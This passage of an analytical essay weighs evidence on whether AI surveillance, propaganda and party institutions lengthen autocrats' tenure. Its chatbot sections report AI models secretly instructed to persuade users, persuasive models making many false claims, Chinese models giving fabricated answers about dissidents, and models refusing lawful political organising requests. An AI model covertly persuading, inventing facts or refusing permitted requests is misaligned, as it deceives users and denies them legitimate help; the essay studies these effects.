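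This response makes the effect of AI hard to measure. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. Weather affects how willing people are to protest and how easily the police can respond, and local governments don't control it. The researchers took 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and used an algorithm to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted little, but it mattered on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China, which suggests that it influenced where unrest broke out when many places were already tense.

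They then examined whether protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in prefectures that already had more police AI. In simplified form, their equation is

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather).

Here, AI is the amount a prefecture's public security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, and weather is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. The full equation also accounts for lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affect the whole country. If c is negative, AI weakens the effect of the weather.

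Beraja and colleagues estimated b at about 0.92 and c at about -0.23. If protest-friendly weather caused 100 extra incidents in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, it would cause about 75 in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, and about 51 in a prefecture with two. When they measured AI and cameras together, an increase of one standard deviation cut the effect of the weather by more than half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference.

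Well-run cities might both buy more technology and have fewer protests, which would make AI look more effective than it is. But AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. Local governments might also have responded to earlier protests with other kinds of repression. If so, the weather should have had less effect in places with more unrest in the previous quarter, but Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern.

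The result is less certain than these numbers may make it seem. In the simplest version of the analysis, c is statistically significant only at the 10% level, although it passes the usual 5% threshold when the analysis controls for population. The weather was outside anyone's control, but the AI purchases were not, so some other feature of the places that bought a lot of police AI could explain the result. The study also counted contracts rather than working systems.

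AI seems to have reduced unrest mainly at its peaks, when conditions favoured protest. In average weather, a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI had only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, and this difference was no longer significant with the full set of controls. AI may also have reduced total unrest, since troubled places tend to buy more AI, which could hide such an effect. Preventing peaks may matter most to a ruler, because small protests rarely threaten a government. But these peaks were local, and AI that prevents a quarter of the extra incidents in one prefecture might do much less against a national uprising.

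The data end in 2020, before China's nationwide protests of November 2022 and before language models could read and summarise millions of messages.

### Cameras, software and people

More recent research also finds that cameras do little without software. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, used 8.2 million street-view images to map surveillance cameras in China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras, but the number of cameras alone had no reliable effect on how many protests a city had. In the most heavily monitored areas, cameras discouraged protests within 200 metres, though some protesters appeared to move a little further away.

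The comparison between cities is only a correlation, so protests may have been falling for other reasons in the cities that bought facial recognition. Its agreement with *AI-tocracy* is still informative because the two studies used different protest data. Cameras without the software were not associated with fewer protests, so surveillance seems to prevent protests mainly by helping the police know whom to look for, rather than by making people feel watched.

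Someone then has to act on the information. Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes* reports that having more human surveillance agents in China made citizens' complaints less likely to escalate into unrest, while having more cameras did not. The agents know local people's worries and can reassure them or promise to look into a problem. They also have an incentive to do so, because an agent can lose two to five points for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action, compared with one point for failing to keep records of patrols.

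AI may help prevent revolts by making the state's local agents do their jobs. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang on China's grid workers, who monitor households and mediate local disputes. Many have to carry phones that track their movements, and have to upload live photos to prove they are on patrol. Zhang's team examined 51,611 government contracts and found that protests fell significantly in cities that used digital tools to monitor grid workers.

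Zhang's finding suggests that monitoring can reduce the quiet shirking Lian describes, but it would probably do little against open refusal once a revolt has begun.

### More arrests and less welfare

Rulers can also prevent protests by giving people what they want. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that dictators spend money on welfare partly because they don't know who their most determined opponents are. In Xu's theory, a successful protest needs both radicals, who are likely to organise it, and moderates, who might join. A ruler who can't tell them apart provides benefits for everyone, which keeps the moderates at home. If surveillance can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than providing benefits for everyone.

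An invented example shows why the ruler might switch methods suddenly. Suppose a county has 20 radicals, and a protest needs at least ten of them. If the police can identify and arrest 30% of the radicals, 14 remain, so the ruler still has to keep the moderates content. If the police can arrest 60%, only eight remain, which is too few for a protest that the moderates could join. In practice, the police would also arrest people who were not radicals, because of the false alarms that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe.

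Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that reached different parts of China at different times. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted person booked a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras in three waves of pilot counties, which were completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Much of this technology was simpler than today's AI.

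Counties in prefectures that completed the first phase by 2005 then spent 4–12% more on police, prosecutors and courts than would otherwise have been expected. The estimate varies with how the analysis accounts for the possibility that more repressive places adopted surveillance earlier.

In the second phase, Xu used a database of people detained for political reasons between 2006 and 2017. Pilot counties detained about 0.1 more people a year than other counties, a large difference given an average of 0.13. The increase remained when Xu excluded Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is especially heavy.

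Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with surveillance. After the first phase, annual security spending rose by about 29 million yuan more in the average county with a completed system than in other counties. Welfare spending rose by about 31 million yuan less, and agricultural spending by about 10 million less. The shortfall was larger than the extra security spending, so Xu doubts that counties cut back only to pay for more police.

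The evidence on public services is more mixed. Counties with the new cameras had about 2% fewer hospital beds than expected, but they had no clear difference in the number of welfare centres or schoolchildren. The counties also produced about 5% less grain. Xu treats this as a sign that local governments were giving farmers less support, but it could also mean that the pilot counties were urbanising faster.

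Other dictatorships also seem to combine digital tools with force. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) compared countries' use of digital repression, a broad category that includes surveillance, internet shutdowns and online disinformation, and found that more of it led to more use of methods such as torture and imprisonment. This fits Xu's finding that surveillance gives the police more people to arrest, and it counts against the idea that rulers with better technology need less violence.

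If rulers do replace welfare with surveillance, they may come to depend on the surveillance. Citizens who receive less from the government have less to lose from a change of regime, so if the surveillance failed, a ruler who had neglected them for ten years could be in more danger than one who had never installed it.

### Whether the protection grows

Surveillance would give rulers a compounding advantage if using it made it more effective. Beraja and colleagues found evidence for part of this process. In the two years after an AI firm's first public security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, the firm produced about ten more software products than would otherwise have been expected, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers.

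One likely reason is that police contracts give firms access to huge amounts of data, which they can use to develop other products. Firms with these contracts were also about three times as likely to start exporting as firms whose first contract came from another part of the government in a similarly troubled place. Firms without contracts didn't seem to lose out.

The comparison with firms that worked for other parts of the government matters because any government contract might help a firm grow. Public security contracts led to about ten more products than other contracts did. After controlling for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to about four and was no longer significant. The difference was significant, however, when Beraja and colleagues used the weather to predict which places would have unrest.

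"AI-tocracy" concludes that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other because unrest leads the police to buy AI, the purchases help firms develop better AI, and the AI helps the government suppress unrest. It adds that China's political stability doesn't yet come mainly from AI.

The last step is the least certain because a count of software products doesn't measure how well the software works, and Beraja and colleagues didn't test whether newer products prevented more unrest than older ones. The process may also limit itself. If the police buy AI because of unrest, successful suppression should reduce their purchases.

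If surveillance technology keeps improving, autocrats could last longer in later decades without long-serving rulers gaining any advantage over new ones. A new leader of China, for example, would inherit the same firms and databases. If better software cut every autocrat's risk of losing power by 5% a year, the risk in 2030 would be about 40% lower than in 2020, both for a ruler in office since 2020 and for one who had just taken power.

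New rulers elsewhere can also buy surveillance technology. Frantz and colleagues cite a finding that the Chinese company Huawei had supplied it to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes. They contrast this with East Germany, whose secret police had about one spy for every 66 citizens, far more than most dictatorships could recruit and train.

Democracies use similar tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems, including British police vans with live facial recognition and Russia's Sfera system, and found weak safeguards in democracies as well as autocracies. The study maps how governments built and used the systems, so it is evidence of how far the technology has spread but not of whether it prevents protests.

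Some evidence also suggests that the effects of surveillance fade. By 2017, Xu's pilot counties were detaining no more political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. Other counties may also have installed cameras by then. The ruler would be safer if most dissidents had been arrested, but not if they had learned to hide, and the data don't show which happened.

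Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that people who know they are being watched follow the rules more closely at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to surveillance and reassess the risk of disobeying. Like the adaptation Anastasopoulos and Lian expect, this weakening would work against a compounding advantage. It may matter less for organised opponents, because cameras can still identify people who have stopped worrying about them.

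### What rising protest can show

The China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American organisation Freedom House, records protests and other public dissent in China. Carrozza and colleagues point out that, according to the Monitor, incidents have continued to rise even as digital control has increased. They say this is because surveillance can make protest more dangerous but doesn't remove the reasons for it, such as unpaid wages or lost land.

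Rising protest doesn't show that surveillance has failed, as Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a country has 100 protests a year, and then an economic slump doubles the number of people with a serious grievance. Without surveillance, there would be 200 protests. If surveillance prevents a quarter of them, there will be 150, which is still 50% more than before the slump. To know whether surveillance worked, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it, which Beraja and colleagues tried to do using the weather.

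The number of recorded protests can also change when the actual number doesn't. If a monitoring project goes from finding 20% of protests to finding 30%, its count will rise by half. The China Dissent Monitor began only in 2022, when China already had an extensive surveillance network, so it has no data from earlier years for comparison.

Missing records could also make surveillance look more effective than it is. A government that buys facial recognition may get better at censorship too, so protests could still happen but go unrecorded. Beraja and colleagues found similar effects on protests, demands and threats. They argue that this makes censorship an unlikely explanation, because some of these events are more politically sensitive than others. Their argument weakens the censorship explanation but doesn't rule out censorship that affected all three.

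The Monitor's record is good evidence that surveillance has not made protest impossible. It is weaker evidence about the danger to the leadership, because a wage dispute at one factory is very different from a campaign to remove the government. Rulers may even tolerate some public complaints. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that China's Communist Party often leaves posts about local corruption online, which helps it watch local officials.

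### From fewer protests to longer rule

The Chinese studies compare places under the same national government, which stayed in power throughout. They can show whether surveillance reduces local protest, but finding out whether it keeps a regime in power requires comparing countries.

Frantz and colleagues found that digital repression lowered the risk of protest in dictatorships. Dictatorships that used more of it also tended to last longer, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. The difference might not be a result of digital repression, since a secure government has more time and money to build a surveillance system.

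Regimes fall too rarely for a short study to detect a modest effect of digital repression, so the weak result doesn't show that there is no effect. Suppose a study covers a combined 750 years of rule by dictatorships with little digital repression and 750 years by dictatorships with a lot. If 4% of regimes in the first group fall each year, there will be about 30 collapses, and a 20% lower risk in the second group would mean about 24. A difference of six could easily arise by chance, so the study would probably miss a real effect of that size. Protests are much more common than collapses, so an effect on protest is easier to detect.

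A government can also fail to prevent a revolt but survive it by force, as Iran's did in January 2026. A ruler with better cameras but less obedient security forces might have faced fewer protesters and still lost power.

The more often protests bring rulers down, the more a ruler gains from preventing them. Popular uprisings accounted for 11% of the forced exits in Svolik's count, and adding public pressure to democratise brings the share to about 20%. That count ended in 2008, and Frantz and colleagues argue that mass mobilisation has since become the most frequent and destabilising threat to dictatorships. The table therefore includes a hypothetical case in which mass mobilisation causes half of all exits. The table uses the earlier flat curve, on which a ruler in year 10 has a 14% chance of reaching year 20, and assumes that surveillance doesn't affect other ways of losing power.

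| Share of exits caused by mass mobilisation | Chance of reaching year 20 if surveillance prevents a quarter of these exits | If it prevents half | If it prevents all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 15% | 15% | 17% |
| 20% | 15% | 17% | 21% |
| 50% | 18% | 23% | 37% |

If surveillance prevented a quarter of these exits, roughly its estimated effect on weather-related unrest in China, most rulers would last only slightly longer. Even a system that improved every year could do no better than the last column, because it would leave the risk of a coup unchanged. The assumption that preventing a quarter of protests would also prevent a quarter of successful uprisings could be wrong in either direction. Stopping small protests might prevent the rare one that would have grown into a revolution, or the police might contain small protests but lose control of a very large one.

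The gain would be greater if preventing protests also prevented coups. Xu suggests that it might, because a ruler who can stop protests early relies less on the army to suppress them, which may leave the army less able to take over. Generals would also have fewer chances to abandon the ruler in front of a hostile crowd, as Romania's did in 1989. Xu leaves the possible effect on coups to future research, but it could matter more for a ruler's tenure than the direct effect on uprisings. Even a 20% reduction in the risk of a coup would help the rulers in Svolik's count more than eliminating popular uprisings.

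## Does propaganda keep rulers in office?

Surveillance makes it harder for people to act against a ruler, while propaganda might make them less willing to try. It could do this by persuading them that the ruler governs well, making them fear the state, or distracting them. Which of these it does affects how long the ruler stays in office, because belief, fear and distraction don't last equally long.

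### Persuasion, fear and distraction

Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) that many modern dictators survive mainly by convincing the public that they are competent, and use less violence than earlier dictators did. Most citizens can't observe a ruler's ability directly, so they judge it from their living standards and the news. The elite is better informed, so the ruler has to censor its members or pay them to keep quiet.

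If this is right, citizens learn more about a ruler every year. Without propaganda, incompetent rulers would tend to fall early, and the average hazard would drop because the remaining rulers would be more competent. Propaganda would delay the exposure of incompetent rulers, so tenures would be longer. But the hazard would fall less steeply, because more incompetent rulers would still be in office after ten years.

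Haifeng Huang's *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) argues that propaganda can deter dissent even if nobody believes it, because a government that can fill every newspaper and classroom with slogans shows that it also has the resources to deal with dissenters. Huang surveyed Chinese university students and found that those with more exposure to political education thought the government was stronger and were less willing to take part in dissent, though they didn't think better of the government. In later survey experiments, he found that crude propaganda lowered people's opinion of the government but also made them less willing to protest.

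A new ruler who inherits this propaganda machinery would benefit immediately, which is a level effect. But the protection could disappear quickly if the state began to look weak, and the resentment would remain.

Molly Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that Chinese censorship mostly works by making information tedious to find and by flooding people with other material. Determined people can get around it, but most don't bother. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts (2017) studied more than 43,000 social media posts from the leaked emails of a district propaganda office. The people who wrote the posts, mostly government employees, rarely argued with critics. They praised the country or changed the subject, often in bursts when protest seemed possible. King and colleagues estimate that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year. This kind of distraction should help a new ruler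 as much as a long-serving one, and should stop helping when the posts stop.

### Propaganda and protest

*Propaganda and Protest in Autocracies* (2021), by Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, provides some of the best evidence that propaganda affects what people do. They collected more than four million articles from state-run newspapers in 30 countries and compared the amount of pro-regime coverage with the timing of protests. When coverage rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a protest the next day fell by 15%. Half of the effect was gone within five to ten days, and very little remained after a month.

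Rulers choose when to publish more propaganda, so the estimate depends on how well the analysis accounts for other things that affect protest. It also can't show whether readers stayed home out of belief or fear. In a later book, Carter and Carter argue that whether propaganda works through belief or fear depends on the regime. Rulers who have to win elections, even unfair ones, need propaganda that people might believe, so they admit some failures. Rulers without this constraint can publish absurd praise, which shows citizens how little their opinion counts.

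Nobody seems to have measured how much propaganda adds to a ruler's tenure. The direct effect may be small, because mass mobilisation caused only a minority of the forced exits in Svolik's count. A permanent increase in propaganda that prevented 15% of those exits would lengthen rule even less than surveillance that prevented a quarter of them. The gain would be larger if the effects of daily propaganda accumulated, or if allies hesitated to overthrow a ruler they thought the public admired.

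The rapid fading is also evidence against the idea that propaganda gives rulers a compounding advantage. If its effects wear off within a month, a ruler has to rebuild them every month, however long he has been in office.

### Persuasion by chatbot

AI could make propaganda more effective by turning it into a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI model instructed to change their mind. On average, the conversation moved their opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first.

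When researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o on their opinions remained. If the effect faded at a constant rate, half of it would be gone after about three weeks. Carter and Carter found that the effect of newspapers faded faster, but they measured protests rather than opinions.

Tailoring propaganda to each person, which worries Amodei, added less than one point in these experiments. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the most persuasive combinations were also less accurate, with about 30% of their claims wrong. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found smaller effects, of 2.5 to 4 points, and no clear benefit from tailoring.

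All these participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use one for their own purposes. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

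| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median number of words about basic income | 54 per relevant conversation | 212 |

The models could persuade people. In a separate test, a single conversation moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other. But the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of ordinary conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings for it.

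The rarity of persuasive messages doesn't fully explain the result. The third of users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion received 2.4 times as many persuasive messages as the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. The weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect. These findings don't support the idea that the effects of small amounts of AI persuasion add up over time, though eight weeks is short compared with a ruler's tenure.

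### When the state controls the chatbots

Pan told Truex that she was not sure the experimental effects would appear in real life, because people get information from many sources and rival parties would all use AI to compete for their limited attention. Velez and colleagues' results support her point about limited attention. They are less informative about competition, because American politicians say little about basic income and users probably heard few arguments about it from anyone else.

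That also makes the experiment more relevant to autocracies than it may seem. A state that blocks its rivals' messages removes the competition, but people may still not be interested in its own. The chatbot had little competition on its subject and still barely changed anyone's mind.

Blocking could still help a ruler keep opinions from changing. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students at two Beijing universities free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half never used it, and few of the others read foreign political news. The researchers paid some students to take quizzes about that news. Those students kept reading it after the payments stopped and became more critical of the government. This fits Roberts's argument that a small obstacle is enough to deter most people. It also suggests that people's views depend partly on the obstacle staying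 in place.

An autocrat could also do things that would be risky for a company. Users in Velez and colleagues' study were slightly more likely to notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. In a country that blocks foreign chatbots, users would have fewer alternatives. A government could even require students or civil servants to have openly persuasive conversations, which were the kind that worked.

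But people who know a chatbot belongs to the government may discount what it tells them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who saw a chatbot as biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to let it challenge their views again. Compulsory conversations might therefore do more to display the state's power, as Huang's theory predicts, than to change people's opinions of the ruler.

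Roberts is more concerned about who controls the models. She told Truex that AI has partly reversed the effect of the internet, which gave people many more sources of information. Most people now take their questions to a few models owned by a few companies, much as they once relied on a few television channels, which governments found easy to co-opt. Pan agrees that whoever controls the models could have great influence if people use them both to write and to learn about the world.

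This kind of influence partly avoids the problem of getting people's attention, because the user has asked the question. But few people ask about politics. Velez and colleagues report that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and politics, public policy or social issues in about 6%.

Pan also sees a limit to central control. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so people can run the models on their own computers and remove some of the restrictions. A government that wanted complete control would have to stop this.

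### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing services that could influence public opinion. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time. Models from elsewhere refused less than 3% of the time.

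The Chinese model with the fewest refusals was the only one released before the rules took effect. One model is weak evidence of the rules' effect, especially since this one came from academia. But the gap between Chinese and foreign models also narrowed on less sensitive questions, so general differences in quality or caution are unlikely to explain the results.

Some answers were false instead of missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to look further, whereas an open refusal might make them curious.

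Newer models still censor, and they are especially likely to refuse to help people organise. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government between requests. The table gives the share of English-language requests the models refused.

| Type of request | Four Chinese-developed models | Four US-developed models |
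|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86% | 23% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| Set in a fictional place | 29% | Under 1% |
| Asks for help organising others | 60% | 15% |
| Only expresses an opinion | 33% | Under 1% |

Chinese-developed models refused 54% of requests to help organise support for the government, compared with 24% of requests to express support for it. This resembles human censorship in China, which King, Pan and Roberts found was aimed less at criticism than at anything that might bring crowds together. When the requests were in Chinese, asking for help with organising had about the same effect, but the gap in refusals between requests about China and those about other countries was much smaller, partly because the models often dodged requests without openly refusing them.

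The models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Liu and colleagues argue that these refusals deprive the ruler of the information about grievances that tolerated criticism provides. The loss may be smaller than they suggest, because a chatbot company can keep a record of a request even if the model refuses it, and a government could ask for those records.

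The pattern varies between models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models would help with political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash helped with 96% of benign claims but only 18% of those critical of China, while for ten of the 19 models the two rates differed by less than ten percentage points. Other governments are interested in such models too. *Position* (2026) lists Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran among the countries with reported attempts to develop models that follow the government's political line.

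### State media in the training data

A government can influence models without regulating them, because models learn from text that the government has written or censored. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained one simple language program on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and another on Chinese-language Wikipedia. The two programs associated very different adjectives with ideas such as democracy and collective action.

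In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of influence in modern chatbots. About 1.6% of the Chinese documents in a large public training dataset matched text from state-coordinated media, rising to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The researchers then trained an open model further on such text. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers.

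Commercial models show a similar slant. In a blind comparison of answers to questions about China's leaders or institutions, human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable than the English one 75% of the time. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The 37-country result is only a correlation, but the training experiment makes it plausible that state media is part of the cause.

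This could give long-serving rulers a small compounding advantage. A ruler who has had twenty years of flattering coverage will have far more of it in the training data than one who took power last year, and foreign companies' models are trained on it too. But Waight and colleagues measured only what models write. They did not test whether readers come to support the government or whether the government lasts longer as a result.

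### The authoritarian data problem

Censorship may also weaken the AI that a government uses to censor. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". An AI filter learns to recognise dangerous posts from examples. If people are afraid to write such posts, the filter has few examples to learn from, and more repression makes the shortage worse.

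The problem should be most serious in a crisis, when people suddenly write things they had kept to themselves. Suppose a filter misses 10% of the 10,000 dangerous posts on an ordinary day, so 1,000 get through. If a crisis raises the number of dangerous posts to a million a day, and unfamiliar slogans raise the share it misses to 40%, then 400,000 will get through each day while the government is most vulnerable.

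Yang tested the argument on a censorship model that a Chinese social media company used to detect political sensitivity. He used it to score 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, according to *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023). Yang found that the model became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Training on more posts from censored platforms hardly helped, because those posts had the same gaps. Adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

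Nathan Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, doubts in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that this improvement is enough for censors. He points out that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad, and argues that this is one reason platforms still employ human censors to judge ambiguous posts.

Newer language models probably avoid part of the problem because their training text comes from all over the world and already includes much of the uncensored material that Yang had to add. Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify political requests in Chinese instead of helping with them. Three of the models did so every time, and they correctly recognised that 95% of the simple criticism was not an attempt to organise people. A censor can also describe a new slogan to a language model in a sentence, whereas an older filter might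 need many labelled examples.

The fourth model, Doubao, refused to classify 62 of the 432 items. All 62 were requests to organise people in China, which are the requests a censor would most want to identify. Roberts made a similar point to Truex, that a government might undermine its own censorship by relying on AI that avoids politics. The government could get around this by asking the company for a version without the restrictions.

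Nobody seems to have tested the newer models in a crisis. Liu and colleagues wrote their requests in plain language, which is easier to classify than a joke or a protester's blank sheet of paper. In September 2025, microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing whether people might live to 150. Law describes how the subject spread on Chinese social media before censors suppressed it, and how a private joke about immortality disappeared from one user's phone without reaching his colleague. The censorship system adapted quickly to an unforeseeable subject, but this was a single case and involved no street protests.

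If newer models still fail in a crisis, they will help a ruler stay in office less than their everyday performance suggests. Suppose a ruler has a 2% risk of losing power in an ordinary year and a 30% risk in a crisis year, and one year in ten brings a crisis. The average risk is 4.8% a year. AI censorship that halved the risk in ordinary years but didn't change it in crisis years would reduce the average only to 3.9%.

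## Does power outlast the ruler?

The security a ruler builds up over decades in office may disappear when the ruler dies. In data from Geddes and colleagues, about half of dictatorships continued after the dictator lost power. A regime's chances of outlasting its leader depend heavily on its type, and the arrangements that help it do so often limit what the leader can do.

### How long each kind of regime lasts

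Geddes and colleagues classify autocracies by who controls policy, appointments and the security forces: a ruling party, a royal family, a group of officers who constrain one another, or a single person. They call the last kind personalist, even if that person is a soldier. Uganda under Idi Amin counts as personalist because Amin shut most other officers out of decisions.

The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years, according to Geddes and colleagues. The median for military and personalist regimes was only eight, while monarchies and dominant-party regimes lasted longest. In a typical year, about 5% of monarchs lost power to an opponent, but only about 2% of monarchies ended. At those rates, half of all monarchs would fall within 14 years and half of all monarchies within 34. Military rulers were the least secure, with a yearly risk of 16–20%, and about 13% of their regimes ended each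 year. (The figures for leaders leave out natural deaths and foreign invasions.)

In personalist regimes, the leader and the regime usually fell together, so they faced about the same risk. One exception was Haiti, where Jean-Claude Duvalier inherited power from his father.

### What personal control costs the regime

Rulers protect themselves by weakening anyone who could replace them. This can lengthen their tenure, but it leaves no strong party or army to hold the regime together after they are gone. It also leaves nobody to protect them if they fall. The table gives the share of leaders who avoided exile, prison and death after their regime collapsed.

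| Type of regime | If a new autocracy followed | If democracy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant party | 36% | 80% |
| Military | 37% | 63% |
| Personalist | 16% | 36% |

Personalist rulers therefore have the most reason to hold on to power until the end, and Geddes and colleagues think this helps explain why these rulers seldom negotiate their departure.

These comparisons don't prove that personal rule weakens a regime. One person may find it easier to take control in a country whose parties and army were already weak, and a regime there might have been fragile under any leader. Geddes and colleagues acknowledge the same problem when they explain why personalist regimes so rarely become democracies.

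### How parties keep their members loyal

Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that party regimes last because they make a ruler's promises believable. Her model starts with a potential rival who can either organise a conspiracy or stay loyal. If controlling the country is worth O, a rebellion succeeds with probability v, and organising and launching it cost c and r, then rebelling is worth

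vO - c - r.

In an invented example, O is 100, v is 30%, c is 5 and r is 10, so rebelling is worth 15. A loyal rival who has built no organisation is no threat, so the ruler has no reason to give them anything, and loyalty is worth nothing. Paying off a rival who has already organised doesn't work, because they can take the money and rebel anyway.

The ruler can escape this problem by letting a party decide who gets which post. Members can then expect to rise through a series of increasingly valuable offices. In a simplified version of Magaloni's model, that prospect is worth

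nδo / (1 - δ(1 + π)),

where n is the chance of receiving an office each year, o is the value of the first one, π is how much the value grows each year, and δ is what a reward next year is worth compared with the same reward now. With n at 50%, o at 2, π at 5% and δ at 0.9, loyalty is worth about 16, slightly more than rebellion. But if members think the party has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, δ effectively falls to 0.81 and loyalty is worth only about 5. Members are loyal partly because they expect the party to last, so a party that begins to look weak can lose them quickly.

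Svolik emphasises that members serve first and are rewarded later. Junior members do dull or unpaid work for years. By mid-career they have done most of this work but are still waiting for most of the rewards, so they would lose a great deal if the regime fell.

Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), one of the world's most durable regimes, shows how limiting a leader's time in office can keep a regime in power. The party's founder, Plutarco Elías Calles, persuaded rival warlords to share power by ruling out his own re-election. The party then replaced the president every six years for almost seventy years, so an ambitious politician could wait for a turn instead of plotting.

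In a study of autocracies between 1950 and 2000, Magaloni found that party regimes outlasted military ones. Party regimes that allowed no other parties lasted longer than those that held multiparty elections, which give unhappy insiders a peaceful way to break away.

Magaloni warns that too much purging destroys a party's promise to its members, but McGovern found that rulers who replaced more of their cabinet tended to stay in power longer. Both could be right, since a purge might protect the ruler while weakening the party that has to manage the succession.

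Automation could have a similar effect, because a party needs posts to give out. If machines took over half the posts in the example, n would fall to 25% and loyalty would be worth about 8, well below the value of rebelling. The ruler would then be safe only if the machines also made a rebellion much less likely to succeed.

Some ruling parties are held together by a revolutionary past as well as by the careers they offer. In their 2022 book *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that regimes born in violent social revolution, as in the Soviet Union, China, Cuba and Iran, are unusually durable. These regimes' radical policies provoke civil or foreign wars. Those that survive have a united leadership, a loyal army built by the revolutionaries, and few independent organisations left to oppose them. The argument rests partly on selection, because revolutionary governments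 that lost their wars fell before they could become durable. The advantage tends to fade as the revolutionary generation dies.

### When an autocrat dies in office

Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when autocrats left office in other ways, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). In *When Dictators Die*, they conclude that the advanced age of many dictators offers little hope of political change.

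Good Authority gives the example of Uzbekistan, where Islam Karimov died in 2016 after 25 years as president. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over, but the elite chose the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and the transition was calm. Agreement among insiders evidently mattered more than the constitution.

The gap between 87% and 43% makes a ruler's death look safer for the regime than it is. Rulers who die in office have usually lasted a long time, so their regimes tend to be strong, and the other exits include revolutions and invasions, which are often meant to end the regime. It is fairer to compare a death with an ordinary year. If the average regime lasts about 14 years, roughly 7% will end in any given year, compared with the 13% that ended after a natural death. That suggests some extra danger, but 13% is only about ten of the 79 cases, and the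 period covered may be slightly longer than a year.

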